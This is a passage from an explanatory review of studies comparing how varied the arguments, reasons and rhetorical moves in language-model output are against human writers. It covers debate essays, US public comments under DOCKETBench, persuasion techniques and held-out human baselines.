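If the models saw the older forums in training, their coverage might be higher there than on a new question. In the six newest Boston Review forums, the diversity instruction recovered 53.8% of human main arguments. If this figure pools the five models, as the 63.1% for all the forums does, coverage was about nine points lower in the newest ones. But those six forums have only about 44 writers in total, so nine points is roughly four arguments. Kim and colleagues treat the result as consistent with the result for all the forums, which seems fair, though familiarity could still help a little.

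More reasoning before the model writes might also help. The main runs used a medium reasoning setting for most models. The researchers also generated essays with GPT-5.5 at its highest setting but report no results for them.

Developers have since released stronger models than these five, but there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment on them. The most similar study is DOCKETBench, which compares models with people on 558 proposed rules but uses GPT-5 and older models and has no diversity instruction. With a plain prompt, the models made between 27.0% and 40.4% of the claims that human commenters had made. These percentages count individual claims within comments, so they are not directly comparable with coverage of main arguments. The models missed most of the human claims even though they commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46% for people.

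### Does the model lack the argument, or just not offer it?

An argument may be missing because the model cannot produce it, or because the model ranks it too low to appear before the list ends. More prompting can help only in the second case. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) proposes telling these cases apart by comparing the answers a model gives by default with those it gives when repeatedly asked for new answers, with all earlier ones ruled out. If the second set is much larger, the model can produce alternatives that it does not give by default.

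They tested this by asking models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist, and checking the names against Wikipedia's lists. In ten separate answers to the same prompt, models named only 1.9 to 4 different people on average. Asking for several names at once produced more, with a median gain of 51 names over all the prompts. Asking for further names in follow-up turns, or ruling out the earlier names each time, produced gains of 83 to 85 for the same number of answers.

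So asking for a list in one reply, as Kim and colleagues did, may miss some of what a model could offer. Asking repeatedly also has limits. When Kirsten and colleagues told models to avoid the names already given, 22% of the rounds still failed to add a valid new one, mostly because the model repeated an earlier name. One older model, Qwen 2.5, gave invalid names 71% of the time. Models also continued to favour the most famous people and left much of each list uncovered. The models in the debates similarly recovered shared arguments more easily than one-offs.

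The method would transfer easily to arguments, although names are simpler and a Wikipedia list is far longer than the list of arguments in a debate with five writers. A researcher could take the parks debate, show a model its own essays, and ask repeatedly for a main argument that is not in any of them. If higher entrance fees appeared in the next few answers, the model was already able to produce the argument, and a user could get it by continuing to ask. If twenty more answers did not include it, a longer conversation would be unlikely to help, and the user would need another source of ideas.

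## Do the reasons and rhetorical moves vary as well?

Models that share a main argument could still support it in different ways. If five essays all say that library fines drive poor families away, a reader learns more when each gives its own evidence than when all five cite blocked library cards. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons and structure of such essays and found that models resemble one another in these too. Studies of public comments and online advice found that models use most of the kinds of appeal people use, but in very different proportions.

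### Different reasons for the same main argument

To study reasons separately from main arguments, Kim and colleagues looked for Times debates in which at least three human writers and all five models defended the same main argument. Sixteen of the 195 debates qualified, with 62 human essays. The table shows how many sub-arguments were unique, using the same sample size for every group within a debate.

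| Essays compared | Unique sub-arguments |
|---|---|
| Different human writers | 41.0% |
| Five models, diversity instruction | 22.9% |
| One model, given sketches of different writers | 18.4% |
| Five models, plain prompt | 9.1% |
| Five models, given a sketch of the same writer | 6.8% |

Even people who agree repeat more than half of each other's reasons, so 41.0% is the realistic standard. The diversity instruction closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the plain prompt and the human writers. That figure is based on one essay from each of five models, which is what a user would get by giving all five the same instruction once.

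For the two rows about sketches, the prompt gave the model a real writer's main argument, background and tone but not the writer's reasons, so the model had to supply its own.

When all five models received a sketch of the same writer, only 6.8% of their sub-arguments were unique. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the sketch keeps models to the assigned perspective. The evidence is weak, because the rate was only 9.1% without a sketch.

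In the more useful comparison, one model received the sketches of several writers, and the unique rate averaged 18.4%, ranging from 15.3% for GPT-5.5 to 22.2% for MiniMax M2.7. Changing the writer varied the reasons more than changing the model did, but the unique rate was still less than half the human rate. One likely explanation is that the writers in each comparison shared a main argument, so their sketches differed mostly in background and tone. A sketch can identify the author as a school librarian, for example, but it doesn't include her experiences at the library desk.

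The sketches also did little to bring out the writers' own reasons. A model's essays on a debate contained 37% to 44% of an average writer's reasons with a plain prompt, depending on the model, and 44% to 47% with the sketches. Even if users tell a model who they are and what they want to argue, it will therefore probably miss many of the reasons they would have given.

People and models seldom agree on a main argument as widely as they did in these 16 debates, so the supporting reasons may be unusually obvious too. Kim and colleagues used a looser rule for the Boston Review forums, allowing the human and model essays to defend different main arguments. The result was similar, with 42.2% of human sub-arguments unique, compared with 16.3% of model sub-arguments.

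Models also reuse reasons on opposite sides of a question. In 26 yes-or-no debates, pairs of opposing essays that models wrote under the diversity instruction shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments on average, compared with 6.5% for pairs of opposing human essays. In a debate about doping in sport, for instance, one essay argued that current testing favours rich athletes who can afford to evade it, while an essay on the other side argued that legal doping would favour rich nations.

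Model essays on opposite sides shared more sub-arguments than human essays did, but most of the difference seems to come from models repeating themselves more in general, rather than from blurring the two sides. Two model essays on the same side shared 60% to 66% of their sub-arguments, compared with 35% to 41% for two human essays. Sharing across sides was about a fifth as common as sharing within a side for models, and about a sixth as common for people.

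### Concrete and general reasons

To see how the reasons differ in kind, Kim and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash sets of human and model reasons, without saying which was which, and asked it to describe recurring differences. Human reasons more often named a specific case, cause or remedy, while model reasons more often relied on an abstract concept, unnamed research or a recommendation that balanced several interests. The table paraphrases some of the published examples, but only the first row compares reasons from the same debate.

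| Human reason | Model reason |
|---|---|
| Companies could prevent data breaches with cheap measures such as complex passwords and frequent software updates. | Security failures create externalities, because the damage spreads far beyond the company responsible. |
| Heavy federal spending on drug enforcement has led to drug offenders making up over half of federal prisoners. | Research indicates that sex offenders reoffend less than other felons. |
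| Bicycle lanes must be physically separated from cars to keep everyone safe, including children. | Good maternal care requires a continuum of support, such as home visits and practical help. |

A general reason can be as good as a specific one. The externalities argument is a standard economic case for regulation, and arguably supports a legal requirement better than a list of cheap precautions does. But a claim about federal prisoners is easier to check than a claim about what research indicates. General reasons also fit many debates, which may be why separate models so often give the same ones.

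The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for repetition. One model identified the patterns, the researchers chose the examples, and they did not count how often people and models gave each kind of reason.

*Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) found a related difference between debate evidence prepared by students and by GPT-4o. The two were similar in ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (emotion). In logos (reasoning), GPT-4o's evidence contained more factual knowledge, while the students' contained more reasoning about cause and effect. This is only modest support, because the study had a sample of 30 and used an older model. The sample is also too small to establish that students and GPT-4o use emotion equally.

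### How the essays are built

Kim and colleagues compared the essays' structure by looking at what each paragraph does and what kind of paragraph follows it. A support paragraph gives grounds, examples or a diagnosis of the problem, and a proposal paragraph calls for a specific course of action. The table shows how often one kind of paragraph directly followed another in human essays and plain-prompt model essays.

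| Step between paragraphs | Times: people | Times: models | Boston Review: people | Boston Review: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support to more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support to proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Concession to proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Rebuttal to proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Rebuttal to more rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

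After a paragraph on how fines keep families away, a human writer would most often add another paragraph of support. A model would be more than twice as likely to go straight to what the council should do. This difference appears in both collections, but others depend on the format. Models' rebuttals took up less space than people's in the short Times essays but more in the long Boston Review ones.

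Paragraph length could explain part of the pattern. A columnist who spreads an argument over six short paragraphs moves from one supporting paragraph to another more often than a model that fits the same argument into two long ones, and these percentages don't adjust for that. The paragraph role labels are also unreliable, because the judge model exactly matched the agreed human labels only about half the time. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but errors that depend on writing style could create one.

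The results for mode of writing are more reliable, because the judge matched the agreed human labels for 91.5% of paragraphs. In the Times debates, 71.5% of human paragraphs were argumentation, meaning that they progress through claims and reasons. The rest explained something, told a story or described a scene. Among model paragraphs, 89.7% were argumentation under the diversity instruction and 89.1% with the writer sketches.

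At those rates, two model paragraphs picked at random would be in the same mode about 81% of the time, compared with at most 59% for two human paragraphs. The diversity instruction asked for varied argumentative flow and discourse moves, so the models clearly did not follow it. However, the same prompt also asked for essays grounded in evidence and reasoning, which favours argumentation. A direct request for an essay built around a story might work better, but none of the study's prompts made one.

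### Public comments with familiar frames and unfamiliar claims

DOCKETBench, the test that Spangher and colleagues built from US public comments, measures claims, frames and style separately. It covers 558 rulemakings in which the proposed rule had 5 to 100 provisions and commenters made at least three claims about them. The human reference set contains 43,371 claims.

For each rulemaking, each model read the provisions and listed the specific claims that members of the public were likely to submit. In a separate task, it wrote a full comment in paragraphs. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, then extracted the argument frames and style markers from the full comments. For example, the claim "The rule should exempt facilities with fewer than 50 employees" could be framed around the cost burden on small businesses. Style markers include attaching supporting documents or citing market trends.

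The table gives the range across five models without personas or other aids.

| What the test compares | Match rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 18.1–30.3% | 27.0–40.4% |
| Frames | 71.6–81.9% | 47.1–59.6% |
| Style | 64.8–80.1% | 58.8–63.3% |

Most of the frames in a model's comment also appeared in real comments on the same rule, but most of its claims did not. The unmatched claims were mostly on topics that commenters had raised. GPT-5 had the highest match rate for frames and the lowest for claims, so its comments would look familiar to an official who has read many real ones but would contain few of the points people had made about that rule.

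Part of the gap comes from how the test works. A judge model compared each claim with only the three most similar human claims, so an equivalent claim further down the ranking would not count. It compared each frame with every group of human frames for that rule, and those groups are broad. In one rulemaking on renewable fuel, 12 human comments contained 80 differently worded frames, which the researchers' program merged into 13 groups with names such as "economic appeal" and "personal experience". A model can match "economic appeal" with almost any remark about costs.

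The prompt for full comments also made matching easier by asking the model to cite evidence, refer to statutes or data, draw on operational experience and propose alternatives, all of which are common in real comments. These scores therefore show that models can write in the manner of a public comment when a prompt describes it, but they are weaker evidence of what models do without such instructions.

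Other aids made little difference to frame coverage. When Spangher and colleagues showed GPT-5 two real comments on other rules, its coverage of frames fell from 59.6% to 55.0%. Persona prompts changed the frame and style scores by less than eight points.

### How the frames can match while the mix is wrong

Spangher and colleagues also labelled each claim with one type of argument. The table compares human claims with those of GPT-5 mini, the only model for which they report this breakdown.

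| Type of argument | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Normative (values, fairness, public health) | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Technical | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Legal | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Procedural (unclear wording, missing details of implementation) | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Economic | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| Experiential (the commenter's own life or work) | 5.8% | 0.8% |

About 45 of every 100 model claims would have to change type to match the human mix. The model also rarely took a clear side. It seldom opposed a proposal outright, and only 2.2% of its claims supported one, compared with 12.2% of human claims.

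The scores for frames can be high despite these results because they count only whether a frame appears, not how often. GPT-5 mini wrote a median of 46 claims per rulemaking. If 4.5% of its claims are normative and each claim is independent of the others, about 88% of 46-claim lists would include at least one normative claim. The model would therefore usually get full credit for normative arguments, even though it makes them at a sixth of the human rate. Experiential arguments are so rare that they would appear in only about 31% of lists.

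The two results also come from different tasks. The frame scores are based on full comments, in which the model was invited to include operational experience, while the argument types come from the lists of claims. A one-line claim about a numbered provision leaves little room for a personal story, whereas the human claims came from comments that people had written freely. The format may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a value judgement fits easily into one line. The model was also told to consider the perspectives of advocacy groups and individuals when it wrote the lists.

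Much of the variety in human comments comes from differences between groups of commenters, each with a fairly narrow focus. When Spangher and colleagues assigned one main concern to each comment, 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs, 67% of law firms' comments were about legal authority, and 39% of labour unions' comments were about safety. A model's comment can mention all of these concerns and still lack the emphasis that a union or a law firm would give.

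The researchers suggest that the text of the proposed rule causes the tilt toward procedural claims. The text is full of section numbers and defined terms, and including it in the prompt may make the model write like the lawyers and officials who draft such documents. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A simple test would be to describe the same rule in everyday language and check whether the share of normative and experiential claims rises.

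Asking a model for a particular rhetorical move can make the move more common, but the model may then use it too often. With a plain prompt, 1.0% of model claims cited a statute, compared with 15.9% of real comments. When the prompt told the model to ground its claims in law, the figure rose to 85.8%, and the researchers warn that many of those citations are probably invented. When the prompt instead supplied evidence from real comments, 26.4% of claims cited a statute. For moves that depend on facts, supplying evidence seems safer than only asking for the move.

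### Established lists of arguments and persuasion techniques

Researchers could use an existing classification instead of inventing categories for each study. The best known in argumentation theory comes from Douglas Walton and colleagues, who describe argument schemes, or common patterns of reasoning. Each scheme has critical questions for finding ways the argument could fail. For example, someone who argues for abolishing library fines because another town did so successfully is arguing from analogy, and a critical question is whether the two towns are similar in relevant ways.

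*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses these schemes to test models' moral reasoning, and its authors knew of no earlier evaluation of that kind. No study seems to have counted the schemes in human and model answers to the same contested questions. Such a count would show whether models leave out whole patterns of reasoning or only use some less often.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) compared the persuasion techniques used by language models and people, using an established list of 40 techniques. They turned each of 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into a question, then simulated conversations in which five models answered. The human sample was 372 of the most popular comments on the same posts.

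People used 27 of the techniques, and models used all of those except threats. But models used logical appeals far more often, in 68.9% of replies compared with 22.6% of human comments. People appealed more often to negative emotions (by 10.3 percentage points) and to the testimony of non-experts (by 7.8 points).

Some of this difference arises because more than a third of human comments contained no persuasion technique, while nearly every model reply contained at least one. Among human comments with at least one technique, about 36% used a logical appeal, which is still only about half the models' rate. The coverage comparison also favours the models, because a rare technique only had to appear once in over 7,600 replies to count.

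Models do, however, change their appeals with the subject. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of model replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% across all topics. This difference fits the suggestion that legal text prompts models to make procedural arguments.

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that model texts contained more tricolons, or series of three parallel phrases, than texts by human experts, but fewer rhetorical questions. Model texts averaged 7.13 tricolons, compared with 3.73 for experts. They averaged 2.28 rhetorical questions, compared with 5.55 for experts and 5.11 for other people. The paper notes that the prompts may have called for a more formal register, which could explain part of the difference. These averages show that model prose differs from human prose, but not how much one model text differs from another.

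People also seem to leave more premises unstated than models do. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) found this difference in a collection of arguments from newspaper columns, debate handbooks and GPT-5 models. For example, a columnist might write only that a child's library card no longer works, and trust readers to supply the principle that children should be able to borrow books. The human and model texts did not all address the same questions, so the sources may explain some of the difference.

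### Personal experience and the effect of editing

Personal experience is the kind of argument a model is least able to supply, but a human author can add it. Whether it stays in the text depends on how the author uses the model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they wished. Those who had the model generate much of their text produced essays with more statistics and expert opinion, less personal experience and about half as many pronouns. The share of their essays that took no side was also 68.9% higher than among people who wrote without a model.

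People chose how much to rely on the model, so heavy users may already have had less to say from experience. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. General revisions reduced pronoun use by 40% to 60%. When the prompt asked only for minimal edits, pronoun use still fell by 31% to 56%. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

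The count includes all pronouns, so it measures first-person writing imperfectly. But the published examples show models deleting conversational remarks and anecdotes, and sometimes changing the essay's conclusion. Authors who want to keep an unusual reason or a personal story should compare the edited version with their draft, even if they asked only for corrections.

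## Are arguments without a human match positions that nobody holds?

When Kim and colleagues told models to vary their essays, between 40% and 52% of each model's distinct main arguments on the Times debates matched none of the human writers' arguments. Each debate had only about five writers, and five people rarely express every view on a question, so the unmatched arguments could be invented positions or views that those writers left out. We can't conclude much from the unmatched arguments until we know how often one person's argument fails to match anyone else's.

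### How many arguments have no match?

In the Times debates, 77% of the models' representative arguments matched a human one when the prompt was plain. When the prompt asked for diversity, the match rate fell to between 47.6% and 60.3%, depending on the model, so the extra variety came partly from arguments that no writer in the debate had made.

The match rate for the Boston Review forums was much lower, at 27.6%, but that figure pools the essays of all five models. Pooling lowers a match rate based on clusters, because arguments that several models share merge into one cluster while each one-off argument remains separate. Suppose each of five models makes the same matched argument about library fines and one unmatched argument of its own. Each model has a match rate of 50%, but the pool contains one matched cluster and five unmatched ones, a rate of 17%. How much of the difference between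 the two collections comes from pooling is therefore unclear.

DOCKETBench, the test based on US public comments, gives a more detailed breakdown. Models are prompted to predict which comments members of the public are likely to submit, so an unmatched claim is also a failed prediction. For each model claim, a program searched for up to three similar human claims on the same proposed rule. A judge model then labelled the points in each pair as the same, opposite, only related or different. The table, based on figures from Spangher and colleagues, shows how the claims were classified when the models had no persona.

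| Model | Same point as a real claim | Only the opposite of a real claim | Similar topic, but a different point | No similar claim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.9% | 8.0% | 61.6% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.1% | 7.3% | 60.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 5.2% | 62.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2% | 12.6% | 55.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1% | 9.3% | 60.0% | 11.6% |

The first column is lower than the match rates of 18.1% to 30.3% because these percentages pool all of a model's claims, while the match rates are averaged over rulemakings. Including runs with personas, 55% to 63% of claims were on the same topic as a real claim but made a point no commenter made, and 8% to 17% were on topics no commenter raised. In a hypothetical example of the larger group, commenters on a library's proposed rule about fines might want children exempted, while a model's claim might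 be that the rule should define when a book counts as overdue.

The unmatched shares are probably too high, because the judge compared each model claim with at most three human claims, while the average rulemaking had 401 human claims and the largest had 12,857. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with the judge on 86.5%. The label for opposite points is less reliable. When four other models reviewed a sample of pairs with that label, they confirmed it only 18% to 33% of the time and mostly called the claims related.

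Many people might also agree with a claim, if asked, even though no commenter made it. The models commented on nearly every provision of a rule, but people commented on fewer than half, so a model's claim about a provision that drew no human comments is unlikely to have a match.

Finally, the breakdown has no human baseline. Spangher and colleagues compared randomly sampled commenters with others on the same rule, but only to measure how often the commenters agreed when they addressed the same point. They don't report what share of a real commenter's claims had no match.

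### Unsampled, unheld and incoherent positions

A position can lack a human match for several reasons:

- People hold it, but nobody in the human reference set expressed it. Some library users may object to overdue notices on privacy grounds even if none of five essayists did.
- One could defend it, but nobody holds it. Perhaps no one has ever proposed that late borrowers should pay their fines to the next person waiting for the book.
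- It is incoherent, or the model credits it to people who reject it. An essay might call for abolishing fines so that the income from them can pay for children's books. A simulated librarians' union might defend fines that the real union wants to end.

All of these lower the match rate equally. A careful reader can spot the incoherent positions without a survey. Positions credited to the wrong group arise mainly with persona prompts, and to recognise them a researcher needs to know what the group thinks. But a researcher can't tell whether anyone holds a position by reading the argument or by checking it against the same few essays.

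Kim and colleagues publish 11 examples of model-generated arguments that no writer in the debate made. All 11 are coherent, but the researchers selected them and may have left out worse ones. The table shows six of them.

| Debate | Model argument with no human match | Human writers | Models that made it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should overcrowded national parks restrict access? | Parks should restrict access and require reservations, putting preservation first. | 4 | 5 |
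| Should corporate-funded research be reduced? | Corporate funding of research on health, safety and the environment should fall sharply. | 4 | 5 |
| Should federal money rebuild coastal properties? | The government should phase out rebuilding subsidies so that owners bear the risk. | 5 | 5 |
| Is veganism good for everyone? | It can't be until everyone has access to affordable and sustainable plant-based food. | 6 | 5 |
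| Should restaurants put salt shakers on tables? | Restaurants should remove them so that people eat less sodium. | 6 | 3 |
| What is the appeal of astrology? | It is now a shared language for connection and self-expression more than a way to predict the future. | 5 | 3 |

The first two arguments answer yes to the question. Several US national parks have since required visitors to reserve entry times, so people do hold something close to the first. It is missing from the human reference set because none of the four writers made it their main argument. Even if half of all potential contributors would have chosen it, four picked at random would all choose something else about 6% of the time. Editors may also have avoided it because it is obvious, and looked for contributors with a less predictable answer.

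When all five models make an argument that no human writer in the debate made, it is probably common in the text they learned from, which suggests that people have made it somewhere, though the models could also share a habit from post-training. In the debate on Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five argued that technology workers moving into government are a necessary corrective for public services. Kim and colleagues call this an invented consensus, since no human writer in the debate argued it. But it is also the favourable half of the compromise that the models gave with a plain prompt, so a model could have produced it by splitting that compromise.

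The coastal argument is different because it resembles the human proposal to cut subsidies and limit development, which the judge counted as missed by all five models. Such a near miss counts against the models twice, as a human argument they failed to cover and as a model argument with no human match.

People can also hold a position without writing about it. Each essay has a single main argument, but its author probably agrees with many others. A writer who defended salt shakers on grounds of taste may also accept that Americans eat too much salt, and may even have said so in passing. The comparison would miss this because it matched main arguments only with other main arguments.

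### Would a second group of people match the first?

The Times data give a rough estimate of how often people match one another. The debates average 5.3 writers. In samples of up to five writers, 65.3% of human main arguments are unique, so only about 35% match another writer's. The match rate rises to 38% when all writers in each debate are included. Both rates are lower than the models' match rates of 47.6% to 60.3%. By the same test, most of the human arguments would also look like positions that nobody holds, even though a person wrote each one.

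The human and model figures aren't exactly comparable, because a human argument can match only those of the other writers in its debate, 4.3 on average, while a model's argument can match those of all 5.3. If every writer had the same independent chance of a match, one more writer would raise the human figure from 38% to about 45%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a few popular arguments account for many of the matches.

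The human figure also counts individual arguments, while Kim and colleagues define the models' match rate by clusters. If two of five writers say that library fines cost too much to collect and the other three each make a different argument, two of the five arguments have a match (40%), but one of the four distinct arguments does (25%). In the Times debates, only about one in five distinct human arguments came from more than one writer. Counting the human arguments by cluster would therefore lower the human figure and widen the models' lead.

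The editors' preference for contributors who disagree has the opposite effect. Writers on the same panel may repeat each other less than writers on two separately chosen panels would, since each panel could have its own economist. If this effect is large, a second panel might match the first more often than the models do.

The calculation shows that, with a human reference set this small, a match rate of about half is not evidence that the models invented positions nobody holds. The same applies to the Boston Review forums, where only 21% of human arguments matched another writer's at a sample size of five. The calculation doesn't show that models match people as well as people match each other.

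This also affects how to read the coverage scores. If two panels of equal size come from the same pool of writers, each will on average cover about the same share of the other's distinct arguments. A second human panel might therefore recover less than half of the first panel's arguments, slightly below the 50% to 55% that a model recovered when instructed to be diverse. Finding out whether models do better or worse than a second human panel would require a real one.

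### A comparison with held-out human answers

Yang, Wenger and So (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, with much larger samples but not on contested questions. Their three tasks were finding unusual uses for a rope, naming ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing short Harry Potter stories. For each task, they randomly split the human responses into a reference sample and a held-out sample of the same size. They then scored the held-out responses and an equal number of model responses against the reference sample.

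They converted each response into an embedding and kept the dimensions that explained 90% of the variation in the reference sample. Two responses match if the distance between their embeddings is at most a threshold, ε. They set ε to the median distance from a reference response to its 15th-nearest neighbour in that sample.

Let H be the set of human reference responses, M the set of model responses, and d(x, S) the distance from a response x to the nearest member of a set S. The two measures are:

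Coverage = (number of responses h in H with d(h, M) ≤ ε) / (number of responses in H)

In-range rate = (number of responses m in M with d(m, H) ≤ ε) / (number of responses in M)

Coverage is the share of human responses that have a model response nearby. The in-range rate is the share of model responses that have a human response nearby, so it serves as a match rate.

The paper illustrates this with an example about the rope. Four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both human answers about cattle, and its second matches the swing. Three of the four human responses have a match, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the three model responses match a human response, so the in-range rate is 2/3. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues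 don't merge similar responses, so a model gets credit for covering each of the two human answers about cattle.

Using a rope as a lash falls outside the human range in this example, but people have thought of it before, and a fifth person might have suggested it.

The researchers tested five open models, all small by current standards (7 to 32 billion parameters), at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. They repeated the random division of the human responses 50 times. The table shows averages over these divisions and, for the models, over all ten combinations of model and temperature.

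| Task | In-range rate, models | In-range rate, held-out people | Coverage, models | Coverage, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 94.4% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 97.7% | 93.0% | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter stories | 96.6% | 89.9% | 46.7% | 88.5% |

On all three tasks, the models stayed inside the human range more often than other people did, but covered about half as much of it or less. A model can easily get a high in-range rate by repeating common answers. At the lower temperature, 99.6% of the uses for a rope that Qwen2.5-7B generated were in range, but they covered only 9.5% of the human responses.

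One in ten of the held-out uses for a rope had no match among 2,000 others, although a person had thought of every one. The lack of a match in a sample of 2,000 therefore does not show that nobody would give an answer. A held-out sample of 200 human responses covered 63.1% of the reference responses, compared with 88.9% for a sample of 2,000. Five writers would probably cover far less of the range.

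Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage of rope uses from 20.8% to 49.5%, while the in-range rate fell from 97.1% to 91.7%. The other two tasks showed the same trade-off, with smaller falls in the in-range rate. Temperature had a much larger effect here than Yao found for opinions, probably because each rope use is at most five words long, so choosing a different word often means choosing a different idea. Yao also started from a higher temperature, 0.7.

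The models covered unusual human answers least well. On the rope task, the model and temperature with the highest coverage reached 70% of the human level overall, but only 41% among the 30% of responses furthest from the centre of the human range. A model can leave out much of the variety in people's answers even when nearly everything it writes resembles something people have said.

These results depend on what counts as close. Yang and colleagues checked 600 pairs of responses using two human annotators and two judge models. For the rope, the annotators and judges found clear similarity in 77% of the pairs counted as covered and 23% of the rest. This supports the coverage measure, although the measure makes many errors, and Yang and colleagues say the check doesn't validate the in-range rate. Changing the threshold changed the size of the gap in coverage, but the models' average stayed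 below the human level at every threshold they tried.

The story comparison is also imperfect, because the human stories were excerpts or short pieces written for a fan site, while the models wrote complete stories on request. The rope data didn't identify the participants, so one person's answers could appear in both human samples and make people seem more alike than they are.

Models probably gave far more unmatched answers in the Times debates than in this study because the debates had a much smaller reference set and a stricter test for a match than embedding distance. The study therefore supports using a held-out human sample as a baseline, but its in-range rates don't show how often models invent opinions.

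### How to test whether anyone holds a position

Wu and Bodhwani call the evidence missing here perspective validity. Researchers who claim that a model represents the range of views on a question should show that the relevant people hold the views it produces or accept them as defensible. Varied output is not enough, because a model can also vary its answers when it is uncertain.

The easiest test is to search a larger collection of human writing. Spangher and colleagues extracted 13.6 million claims from public comments, so a researcher could look for an unmatched claim among comments on similar rules. A clear match would prove that somebody has made the argument, but a failed search would prove much less, because people don't write down everything they believe.

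Recent text also complicates such searches. Spangher and colleagues don't screen out comments that a model may have written, so a match in a 2026 comment could be an argument that another model wrote and a person submitted. That person may sincerely agree with the argument, but the match wouldn't show that anyone would have thought of it without a model. The Times debates avoid this problem because the series ended in 2018.

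A survey can directly test whether people agree with the model arguments that have no human match. Researchers could mix the unmatched arguments from one debate with arguments people wrote for it, without saying which are which, and ask participants whether they agree, disagree or are unsure about each one. Participants could also say whether they had heard the argument before and whether they would give it as a reason themselves, because people may agree with a new argument as soon as they read it, even if they didn't hold it earlier.

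The survey would also need some absurd or self-contradictory statements as controls, since a few participants agree with almost anything. If 3% of participants accept the proposal to abolish library fines and spend the income from them, then 3% support for another statement is no evidence that anyone holds it.

Finding rare views requires a large sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds a view shared by 1% of the population, researchers need about 300 randomly chosen participants. If nobody among 1,000 participants agrees with a statement, they can be fairly confident that support is below 0.3%. If nobody among five agrees, they can only be as confident that support is below about 45%. No survey can prove that nobody holds a position, but knowing that hardly anyone does is enough for most purposes.

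OvertonBench came close to this test, since participants voted on some statements written by a GPT model. But the researchers did not set out to check whether people held the model's views. Researchers could use the same design to test unmatched arguments by adding the controls and comparing support for model-written and human-written statements.

When a model attributes a position to a particular group, researchers must recruit participants from that group to check whether its members hold it. A national survey might find plenty of support for keeping library fines without revealing that librarians oppose them.

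DOCKETBench could provide another baseline without a new survey. Researchers could randomly split the commenters on each rule into two halves, take as many claims from one half as a model usually writes, and match them against the other half. If half of these real claims went unmatched, the models' unmatched claims would be much weaker evidence of invention, but if only a tenth did, the limited sample of commenters would not explain most of the models' unmatched claims.

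### When an unheld argument is useful

For brainstorming, it may not matter whether anybody holds an argument. An objection to a policy can be sound even if nobody has raised it. Suppose a model generates the objection that abolishing library fines would leave the library no way to recover a popular book that forty people are waiting for. The library should consider this objection whether or not a resident would have raised it. A suggestion that matches human opinion could even be less useful, since the library may already know the common arguments.

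The rope task is a good example, because psychologists designed it to measure original thinking. Yang and colleagues suggest that responses outside the human range are arguably less useful. That makes sense for measuring how much of human expression a model reaches, but a use for a rope that none of 2,000 people thought of could be the best answer on the list. It could also be impractical, so someone has to judge whether it would work. An unfamiliar argument likewise needs checking for false premises and bad reasoning rather than for popularity.

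A public agency can use arguments that nobody holds to check a draft rule before publishing it. If a model finds a real contradiction between two provisions, officials can correct it without asking how many people had noticed it.

In simulated opinion research, however, a position that nobody holds is an error, and readers usually can't tell which answers have human support. In DOCKETBench, about 15 of every 100 claims GPT-5 predicted made the same point as a real commenter. An official who treated the whole list as a forecast would prepare replies to many points that nobody raised, and might believe that the public cared about unclear definitions when most people were worried about cost or fairness. The true number of matches is probably higher, because the judge saw so few human claims, but the official can't tell which of the other 85 claims are the additional matches.

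Asking for a shorter list doesn't solve this. Spangher and colleagues varied the number of claims they requested from 5 to 50, and the match rate changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Adding relevant facts from real comments on other rules to the prompt helped more, raising GPT-5's match rate from 18.1% to 24.7%. About three quarters of its claims still had no match, so an agency would need to check them with the people affected before reporting them as public opinion.

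## Do personas, simulated discussions or pooled models do better?

Companies that sell simulated focus groups often give each participant a detailed biography and let the participants talk to one another. If the answers become more varied, it is hard to tell which is responsible. In the main experiment of *More Is Not More*, Yao tested biographies and discussion separately and found that each made the opinions more varied, but that experiment had no human answers for comparison. Studies that compare simulated answers with human ones have found less benefit from personas.

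### How much detail does a persona need?

Yao put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Yao used 20 fictional Americans as personas and described them at four levels of detail. A fifth condition had no persona. The table uses one of the 20 as an example.

| Level | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| None | An instruction to be a helpful assistant |
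| Occupation | One sentence saying that the model is an elementary school teacher, and an instruction to respond from that perspective |
| Basic | Her name, age, race, gender, job and city (a 34-year-old Black woman who teaches in Atlanta) |
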